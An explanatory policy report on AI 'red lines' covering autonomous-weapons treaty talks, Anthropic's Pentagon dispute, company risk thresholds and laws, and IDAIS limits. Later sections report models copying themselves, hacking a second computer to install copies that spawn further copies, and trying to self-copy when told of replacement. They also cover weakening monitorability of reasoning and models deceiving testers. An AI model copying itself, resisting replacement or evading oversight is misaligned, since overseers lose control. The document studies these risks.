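Most supporters of a treaty want two tiers of rules. The first would ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict or control, because an army could not use them lawfully. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the laws of war, would also ban autonomous weapons that target people. The second tier would allow other autonomous weapons under conditions, such as limits on the type of target, the area and the duration of the search. A Harpy hunting military radars for half an hour in an empty desert would fall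 into the second tier, while a drone sent into a city to find and kill men of fighting age would be banned.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres adopted this structure in *A New Agenda for Peace* (2023) and asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. China also says it favours banning some autonomous weapons, but its working papers for the Geneva talks define the unacceptable ones by features that include being impossible to switch off. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban limited to such weapons would barely restrict China.

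The proposed standard for separating the tiers is usually "meaningful human control", a phrase the British campaign group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. States have never agreed on a definition, but supporters generally mean that the person who launches a weapon understands how it will behave where it is used, can limit what it attacks, can intervene in time, and is accountable for the result. The United States prefers the Pentagon policy term "appropriate levels of human judgment", which lets a commander decide that a fast-moving threat calls for very little judgment.

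Negotiators could make much of "meaningful" human control measurable, even though the term sounds too vague for a red line. For each type of target, a treaty could cap the area a weapon searches multiplied by the time it spends searching. A weapon that searches 10 square kilometres for 20 minutes covers about 3 square-kilometre-hours, while one that searches 1,000 square kilometres for a day covers 24,000, or 7,200 times as much. All else being equal, the second weapon has 7,200 times as many chances to encounter a school bus that looks like a troop carrier, and its operator knows far less about what it will find. It is harder to measure whether a tired operator who can intervene would do so.

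### The review conference of November 2026

Countries have discussed these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. Its review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November, was the last realistic chance to start treaty negotiations under the convention before Guterres's deadline.

A clear majority of states proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the proposal was weakened. By Thursday evening the central terms were in square brackets, which mark disputed text, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On the last night the majority gave up the word "protocol" in stages, ending with "an instrument". At about two in the morning it offered to "negotiate, by consensus,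 an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both phrases had been removed, and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

A group of government experts will work on that text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward", but the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Thöni is partly right, because the experts must now produce a text, but any one state can block it at every stage.

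Russia argued at the conference that existing humanitarian law governs autonomous weapons, and cited an earlier paper in which it asked for humanitarian concerns to be balanced against defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. It has previously argued that autonomy could make weapons more accurate and so spare civilians. Mills (2026), in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, lists Israel as a third opponent.

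The argument from existing law is the strongest of these. Commanders already have to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. But those rules do not settle how long a weapon may search on its own, or how much its operator must know about the place where it will strike. Two armies could interpret them in good faith and reach opposite answers, and a treaty could resolve the difference. The American point about accuracy is a good reason to regulate many autonomous weapons under the second tier instead of banning them, but a weaker reason to refuse any binding rule.

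The objectors are a small minority. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted by 164 to 6 to encourage work towards an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The United States, Russia and Israel voted against, and China abstained. At the review conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. Løvold concludes that these states will have to pursue one outside the convention, as governments did with landmines in the 1990s. Russia and the United States could not veto the resulting treaty, but it would not bind them.

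### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

Until early 2026, one limit on autonomous weapons applied to the US military because a supplier, Anthropic, had written it into its terms. Anthropic had a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, and US forces used its model Claude on classified networks. The company ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy for what CCTV News described as "AI-first" fighting forces. He also wanted AI contracts to permit any lawful use, and gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree.

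Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. In a statement on 26 February he wrote that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values, and that today's frontier models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. Only the objection to surveillance has the form of a red line. Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence and offered to help make them reliable, so his objection to them would presumably lapse once they were.

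Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. But it would not, he said, let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. This is a serious argument because a government, unlike a company's executives, answers to voters and courts for how it fights, and an officer in the middle of an operation cannot stop to ask a supplier whether a borderline use is allowed. Still, a department that truly had no interest in either use would have lost little by accepting the two clauses.

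On 27 February, before the deadline expired, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label intended for suppliers that an adversary could use for sabotage. Within hours, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. The agreement permits use for all lawful purposes, but bars the military from using OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control. Because the Pentagon writes that policy, it partly sets its own limit on the models' use in weapons.

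Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco on 26 March, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court, finding that the government had probably violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for publicly criticising it. Her order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. On 8 April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Its judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer harm, but gave more weight to the military's control over its AI supply during a war.

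According to court records, government lawyers suggested that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. An Anthropic executive replied in a sworn declaration that the company could not, because it has no access to the model once the military is running it on classified systems. This answered the sabotage charge well, but it implies that Anthropic would have struggled to notice if the military had crossed either of its red lines. The company could refuse to sign a contract, and a court protected it from retaliation for saying why, but it could not stop the Pentagon from going to a competitor.

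### Who decided at Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Hegseth's deadline. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages about one target every 86 seconds, but many teams can work at once, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on each target. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

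Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly used Claude at the time, and The Next Web reported in June that Amodei did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. He also said that a human makes the final decision.

If so, the strike probably breached neither Anthropic's clause on autonomous weapons nor the understanding that Bessent described, since a person's approval of the target satisfies both. To judge whether that person also exercised control, an investigator would need to know what the system recommended, how old the underlying intelligence was, who had seen the warnings, and how long the officer looked before approving. The Pentagon holds whatever records exist and had not released its findings by 26 November.

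## Company thresholds for intolerable risk since the Seoul summit

Anthropic's contract clauses limited what the Pentagon could do with a finished model. AI companies have also promised to limit what they build. In the most formal of these promises, made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to decide in advance how much risk would be too much, and not to build a model if they could not keep its risk below that level.

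### What companies and ministers promised

The sixteen companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and one Chinese company, Zhipu.ai. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), each agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, to check how close its models were to them, and to explain how it would keep risk below them. If no safeguard can keep risk below the thresholds, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

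That sentence has the form of a red line, and Beth Barnes, founder of the evaluation group METR, used the term in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. But each company sets its own thresholds. It should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", and choose thresholds whose breach someone can assess. The commitments carry no penalty, and their opening paragraph weakens them further by treating all eight numbered paragraphs, including the one with the promise not to build, as approaches that "may evolve in the future". A company that changes its approach only has to publish its reasons.

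Governments promised less than companies did. On 22 May, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU issued a statement, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in making chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify thresholds with companies and researchers, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, though they had not committed to adopting any. China did not sign the ministers' statement, and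 the Paris summit of February 2025 ended without any shared thresholds. That left only the companies' own frameworks, which were due by the same date.

### How OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example to examine in detail because OpenAI was still applying it in September 2026, when one of its models reached the highest level.

OpenAI first chooses which dangerous abilities to track. An ability must be measurable and have a plausible way to cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and must be something nobody could have caused in the same way with the tools of 2021. Three areas meet these criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.

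Each area has two levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It is Critical if, given tools but no human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

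OpenAI runs frequent automated tests and occasional slower, more thorough studies to determine which level a model has reached. A model at the High level needs strong protection against theft during development, and safeguards against misuse before release. If it reaches High in cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

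OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different departments, recommends what to do. According to the company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, its leadership makes the final decision. A board committee oversees those decisions, but nobody outside the company has a vote.

OpenAI must "halt further development" only if a model reaches the Critical level, and the halt lasts until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 framework does not define that standard, so OpenAI could resume once it had written one that satisfied its own leadership.

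### Astra reaches the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, shortly after its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the company's response to both events. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, isolated risky work from the internet, and extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing required for the monitored activity.

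OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system kernel and built working attacks on them. The framework does not define how many critical systems count as "many", so OpenAI had to judge whether its evidence was enough. It then released the model with stronger safeguards.

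OpenAI applied its strictest security rules to Astra because of the threshold. It is hard to tell how much of the slowdown the threshold caused, because OpenAI would probably have tightened security after the Hugging Face breach anyway. Some training and testing of Astra continued in August under the new rules, while much of the rest waited for better security. This may well have been consistent with the framework. For the 25 days before 1 September, Astra only "might" have been at the Critical level, and by the time OpenAI was sure, it could cite new safeguards. A company can therefore cross its highest threshold without its own rule ever clearly requiring it to stop.

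InfoQ also reports a substantial decline in how well people can monitor Astra's written reasoning. OpenAI's monitors examine that reasoning, among other things, so the company's Critical safeguards depended partly on a technique that was becoming less reliable in the model that needed them.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dated to 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that had once been hypothetical.

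### Google DeepMind and a Chinese framework

Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", which resemble OpenAI's thresholds. In April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels, which prompt an assessment and proportionate safeguards before a model reaches a critical one. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, it also raised its security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* explains that an internal body must approve a safety case, a documented argument that the model is safe enough, before broad release. Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind therefore makes its own decisions, but its approval is a condition of release, whereas OpenAI's Critical level is supposed to interrupt development.

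Zhipu.ai did not publish a framework by the February 2025 deadline. The closest Chinese equivalent is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. Its yellow lines serve as early warnings, and its red lines mark intolerable risk. If a model crosses a yellow line, the developer must strengthen safeguards and control its release; if it crosses a red line, the developer must suspend development, deployment or both. When the laboratory tested recent Chinese and American models that year, it found that some had crossed yellow lines but none a red line.

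On paper, this is firmer than TC260's national framework, which sets no level at which a developer must stop. It is also firmer than OpenAI's rule in one respect, because crossing a red line leads to suspension rather than a search for a standard that would let work continue. But Chinese companies are free to ignore it, and a laboratory that finds that its model has crossed a red line would have to enforce the suspension on itself.

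### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had made the best-known promise of this kind in September 2023, eight months before Seoul. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into "AI safety levels", each with its own safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures could not keep up.

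On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed that commitment. It argued mainly, as quoted in Shapero's *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (2026), that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world might be less safe. The company had hoped for an industry consensus on risk, but none had formed. In a statement reported by Firstpost, Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. A board member, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". That comparison supports the critics more than the company, because Ulysses had himself tied up so that he could not change his mind when he heard the Sirens.

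The argument is reasonable in some conditions. Suppose a careful company has a 1% chance of causing a disaster next year, and two careless rivals have a 3% chance each, so the total is about 7%. If the careful company pauses, the total falls to about 6%, unless the rivals become more dangerous without it, perhaps because they no longer feel pressure to match its safeguards or lose the benefit of its research. The pause makes the world less safe only if it raises the rivals' combined risk by more than one percentage point.

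But Anthropic had promised to pause only if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, and in that situation it would no longer be the careful company in the example. If its own risk had risen to 4%, pausing would be a mistake only if it raised the risk from rivals by more than four percentage points. The argument against pausing is therefore weakest in the cases the promise was meant to cover. Anthropic is also now weighing the advantages of staying at the frontier against the danger of its own model, which a red line would not allow.

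Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many informed outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. He asks why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic could not keep one. Whether Anthropic also broke its Seoul commitments depends on which part of them is applied. Dropping its commitment to pause is hard to reconcile with the promise not to develop a model whose risks it cannot contain. But Anthropic published the change and its reasons, which is all that the opening paragraph of the Seoul commitments requires.

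OpenAI's framework already allowed for the same reasoning. Since April 2025, it has let the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that the company announces the change and overall risk does not rise meaningfully. Adjusting requirements is less drastic than removing a commitment, but it also makes the limit depend on what competitors do.

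### What replaced the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now relies mainly on disclosure. The company recommends safety measures for the whole industry, publishes a roadmap of its own goals, and issues risk reports, with provision for external review. Anthropic would not have to halt a model if it missed a roadmap goal, but the goals can be demanding. In February it set a goal of building an internal method that would match the combined efforts of hundreds of outside testers at finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished in October, almost three months early.

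The policy also changes quickly, with four further versions between February and 8 July (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August records updated thresholds for automating AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Revising a threshold makes sense when it turns out to measure the wrong thing, but a company that can revise its thresholds several times a year can also revise one just before a model reaches it.

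Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI speeding up AI research (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). On 30 November, nine months after the company gave up its promise to pause, Amodei announced that it had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The announcement concerns release, whereas the old promise covered training. In the essay containing the announcement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

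Both companies slowed down in 2026, somewhat to their own disadvantage, which is evidence against the most cynical reading of company frameworks. But Anthropic did so after deleting its commitment, and OpenAI chose for itself how much work to suspend, so outsiders cannot count on either company doing the same next time.

OpenAI has since asked for thresholds that would apply to every laboratory. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a plan that would require developers to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of agreed limits. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. Shared limits would address Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, but OpenAI has not proposed a figure for the first limit or a way to pass the check.

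### What the law has added

Legislators have turned parts of the Seoul promises into duties, while leaving the choice of limit almost entirely to the companies.

The EU comes closest to having a rule that can stop a model. Its AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 offers one way to comply. Signatories must define levels of risk, state which they consider acceptable, and proceed with a model only if its risks fall within those levels. A signatory that proceeded despite unacceptable risks would struggle to show that it had met its legal duty. But signatories write their own criteria, so a company willing to accept more risk can lawfully go further. Meta refused to sign the code and has to show compliance with the Act another way.

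California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* summarises the law's definition of a catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. This definition determines which harms a framework must cover but sets no limit on how likely those harms may be, so a developer that put the chance of such a disaster at one in 20 would have the same duty to publish a framework as one that put it at one in 20,000.

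Requiring companies to keep their published promises also gives them a legal reason to promise less. Companies can also put their more ambitious promises in documents the law doesn't cover. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for the California law, so the state probably could never have enforced the pause commitment that the company deleted in February.

New York came closer to setting a limit. The RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments removed that ban and brought the law closer to California's. The Paypers, a financial news site, reported in November 2026 that from 1 January 2027 developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

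Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to do so. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. Auditors can find that a company ignored its framework, but they cannot hold it to a limit that the framework does not contain.

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. Amodei writes that the accord also favours evaluators who work inside the companies, as some now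 do at Anthropic. These commitments concern how companies supervise themselves and do not set a level of risk at which a company must stop.

| Instrument | Legal force | Main duty | Who sets the limit on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Voluntary | Set thresholds; do not build a model that cannot stay below them | The company |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Voluntary route to meeting a binding duty | Proceed only if risks are acceptable | The company |
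| California SB 53 (2026) | Binding | Publish a framework and follow it | The company |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Binding | Publish a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | The company |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Binding | Annual independent audit from 2028 | The company |
| White House accord (2026) | Voluntary | Safety teams, outside auditors, internal controls | No limit on risk |

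Amodei's essay proposes legislation that would go further and set two limits that a company could not rewrite: a speed limit on self-improving AI and government control over the pace of frontier development.

### What a limit on risk would have to measure

Legislators have not set the limit themselves partly because nobody has a reliable way to calculate it. The 22 experts whose workshop led to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* discussed how to develop one. Company thresholds are mostly based on what a model can do, but the risk also depends on who uses it, how often they try to cause harm, and how well their targets can defend themselves.

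Risk can change while a model's capability stays the same. Suppose 100 criminal groups a year try to shut down a hospital network. An attack has four steps, each with a 30% chance of success, so 0.3⁴, or 0.81%, of attempts succeed, which is a little under one a year. A new model then raises the success rate of two steps to 60%, and the expected number of successful attacks rises to 3.2 a year. If hospitals respond with better defences that cut the success rate of one of the other steps to 10%, the number falls to about 1.1. The model is equally capable with or without the new defences, so both cases fall on the same side of a capability threshold, although the risk is three times as high without them.

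The workshop report discusses a method from Murray and colleagues. In outline, researchers estimate how often cyberattacks begin, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage results, first without AI and then with it. Experts judge how much a model's score on a hacking test should raise each probability, and a computer simulation combines the uncertainty in their estimates. A regulator could then forbid any model that adds more than a set number of successful attacks a year.

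Errors in the experts' estimates multiply across the four steps. If all four estimates are too low by a factor of 1.5, the true number of attacks is about five times the calculated number (1.5⁴), so a calculated 3.2 attacks a year could mean 16. If all four are too high by the same factor, the true number is below one. A company that wanted to release the model and a regulator that wanted to block the release could both find figures to support their positions.

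Another method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of how each factor changes the probability of others. It can include defences as well as attacks, and can estimate the chance that a threat crosses a regulator's limit. But a standard network cannot contain loops, such as attackers and defenders adapting to each other. The number of probabilities it needs can also become unwieldy. A yes-or-no factor that depends on ten others of the same kind needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations, and one that depends on 20 needs them for more than a million. There is little data for estimating these probabilities for attacks that have never happened.

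Nuclear engineers made progress on a similar problem. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large study to estimate the chance of a reactor disaster by breaking it down into smaller failures, such as a faulty valve or a loss of power. This worked because engineers could list most of the ways a reactor might fail. No such list exists for general-purpose AI models, and some of their failures may involve deliberately evading their testers.

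Touzet and colleagues, whose work the workshop report also describes, therefore recommend firm guarantees against a few categorically unacceptable events and probability estimates for everything else. A legislature could adopt part of this now, for example by forbidding the training of a Critical-level model on any computer connected to the internet. An inspector can check compliance with that rule without agreeing with the company about the probability of disaster.

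## The line against AI that copies or improves itself

A threshold in a company's framework binds only that company, which can rewrite it. In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists proposed limits for every developer, the first of which was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself on its own. Researchers have since claimed several times that models have crossed the limit on copying. The limit on self-improvement had become more urgent by the end of 2026, and it is much harder to say what would count as crossing it.

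### The five lines from Beijing

The scientists met through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin first convened in October 2023. The second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, produced the list of red lines. IDAIS's *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu.ai, also signed. Zhipu.ai joined the Seoul commitments two months later. Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic signed the Beijing statement, though an Anthropic researcher signed the next one.

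| Red line | What the scientists ruled out | Ability or action |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Being able to copy or improve itself without human approval and assistance | Ability |
| Power seeking | Acting to increase its own power and influence unduly | Action |
| Assisting weapon development | Substantially helping anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violating the biological or chemical weapons conventions | Action |
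| Cyberattacks | Being able to carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm | Ability |
| Deception | Being able to mislead designers or regulators consistently about whether it would or could cross the other lines | Ability |

Three of the five IDAIS red lines forbid an ability, so a model can cross them during a test without harming anyone. The line on copying and improvement is also wider than its title implies, because it covers creating new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities" as well as exact copies. That includes much of what an automated AI researcher would do.

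The line on deception protects the other four, because a clean test result is very weak evidence if a model can hide an ability from its testers.

The scientists put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to demonstrate convincingly that a system will not cross a line. They suggested three kinds of evidence, which differ greatly in strength: rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proof. Testing can show that a model failed to copy itself in 200 attempts, but not that it will always fail. No developer has published a proof that a large language model will never copy itself, so a company free to choose its evidence would choose testing.

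To enforce the lines, the scientists proposed that governments register the largest models and training runs. Developers would have access to global markets only if an international audit found that their country's rules met a common standard. The scientists also wanted reliable tests in place before any model came close to a line.

### What the later dialogues changed

Six months later, in Venice, the group added a stage before each red line. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), a model below an "early-warning threshold" needs only limited testing. Above it, the developer must submit a safety case, and governments could require independent experts to approve it before any further training. The companies' own frameworks reserve that approval for company leaders.

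By the Shanghai meeting of July 2025, the scientists believed that some systems already had the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' safety efforts. They asked for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate verification. The emphasis had moved from systems' abilities to their actions, perhaps because several of the forbidden abilities were beginning to appear.

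The London statement of April 2026, which Tsinghua University reproduces in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), concerns criminals, terrorists and lone individuals who use AI for cyberattacks or to make pathogens. It mentions loss of control only as a future risk and does not use the term "red line". The signatories want governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that trigger testing and a delayed release, and to put them in "a legal compact". This demand is more modest than Beijing's and probably easier for a government to accept, since it can lift a delay once engineers have repaired the weaknesses a model could exploit.

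### Tests of whether models can copy themselves

Nine months after the Beijing meeting, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two freely downloadable models had crossed this line. The four researchers, at Fudan University in Shanghai, gave each model ten attempts to produce a running copy of itself. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 succeeded nine times and Meta's Llama 3.1 five times. An attempt counted as a success if, without human help, the model made a copy that worked like the original, ran separately from it and stayed running. Both models were weaker than the flagship systems for which OpenAI and Google had reported little risk of self-replication. A Fudan follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), found that 11 of 32 systems could copy themselves.

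These results do not fully support the first paper's title. The researchers told the models to replicate themselves and supplied equipment with room for a second copy, and nobody tried to stop them. This is closer to installing software than to escaping from a laboratory. The models also sometimes failed, and in one attempt a model shut down the program it was running on.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took a more cautious approach in 2025 with RepliBench, a set of tests that divides replication into separate skills. According to the summary in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of success in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, if it could try each task ten times. A model can meet that standard by succeeding in only 7% of single attempts, since it will then succeed at least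 once in ten about half the time.

AISI also tested the skills separately, but a model that completes each of four stages 70% of the time will complete all four in a row only 24% of the time. RepliBench was therefore evidence that models had most of the component skills, but not that they could combine them.

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported fast gains in models' ability to copy themselves, and Hyperight gave a 60% success rate for two leading models. However, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the replication tests as "simplified".

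Air and colleagues, of the nonprofit Palisade Research, tested the whole process in May 2026. Unlike the Fudan team, they required the model to break into a second computer and set up a working copy of itself there.

| Model | Success rate when the model tried | Success rate counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
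| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |

Air and colleagues report the rates in the middle column, which exclude runs in which the model refused. Those rates are the right measure of ability, but a regulator would also want the rates in the right column, which include them, because a refusal is a safeguard that worked. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, so its safeguards more than halved its success rate. But refusals offer little protection in a model that anyone can download, because users can retrain it to stop refusing.

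The experiment has other limits. The Claude and GPT models installed a copy of a Qwen model rather than of themselves, because their companies keep their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on company servers. The target computers were easy targets with no active defences, and the researchers again told the models what to do. Still, some of the copies made further copies, in one case three in succession within three hours of a single instruction. Stronger models have appeared since, so the rates probably understate what models can do at the end of 2026.

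Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) are much more hesitant in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They rate autonomous replication "speculative" because the results of the Fudan work and RepliBench conflict. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of replication. Their review, published in October, covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it does not settle what newer models can do. They add that responsible researchers may never be able to run a realistic test of the most dangerous abilities. For replication, such a test would mean releasing a model onto the open internet to see whether it spreads, which nobody should do.

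### What counts as crossing the line

The dispute about the Fudan result is partly about the word "and" in the Beijing text, which says that no AI system should be able to copy itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". In the tests, people approved the copying by ordering it, but they did not assist. The Fudan team was right to say that models had crossed the line if a system needs both approval and assistance to stay within it. But if the aim is to prevent copying that nobody asked for, the tests showed only that the models can copy themselves when told to.

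Air and colleagues distinguish between capability, meaning whether a system could copy itself, and propensity, meaning whether it would try. Their experiment measures only capability. They cite two earlier studies on propensity, in which models sometimes tried to copy themselves under particular conditions, such as being told they would be replaced. Researchers staged those situations, so the results do not show how often a model would try in ordinary use.

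Anthropic and OpenAI have stopped treating autonomous replication as a reason to hold back a model. Anthropic's first policy made it a trigger for stricter safeguards. The company downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from those thresholds in February 2026, the month it released Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI has also moved replication out of the group of abilities that can delay a release. There is a case for both decisions, since the ability to copy files does little damage by itself. But the companies made them as their models were approaching the line, when a fixed limit is supposed to matter.

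A limit on AI's ability to copy itself probably can't work anymore, because the Qwen models are free to download and no government can recall every copy. A limit on the act is still possible. It would forbid operators to let an AI system place a copy of a model on any computer whose owner has not agreed to it. Under this rule, the Fudan and Palisade experiments would be lawful research, and a single unauthorised copy would be a violation even if it did no harm. The rule also identifies someone to punish, which Beijing's wording does not. It would not deter a criminal who deliberately releases a self-copying model, but existing laws on computer intrusion already cover that case.

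### Why improvement is harder to define

It is easier to tell whether an AI has copied itself than whether it has improved itself, because a second system is either running or not. Programs have helped people write better programs for decades. Field and colleagues cite compiler optimisation, in which software automatically makes other code more efficient, as an example of how blurred the idea of self-improvement is.

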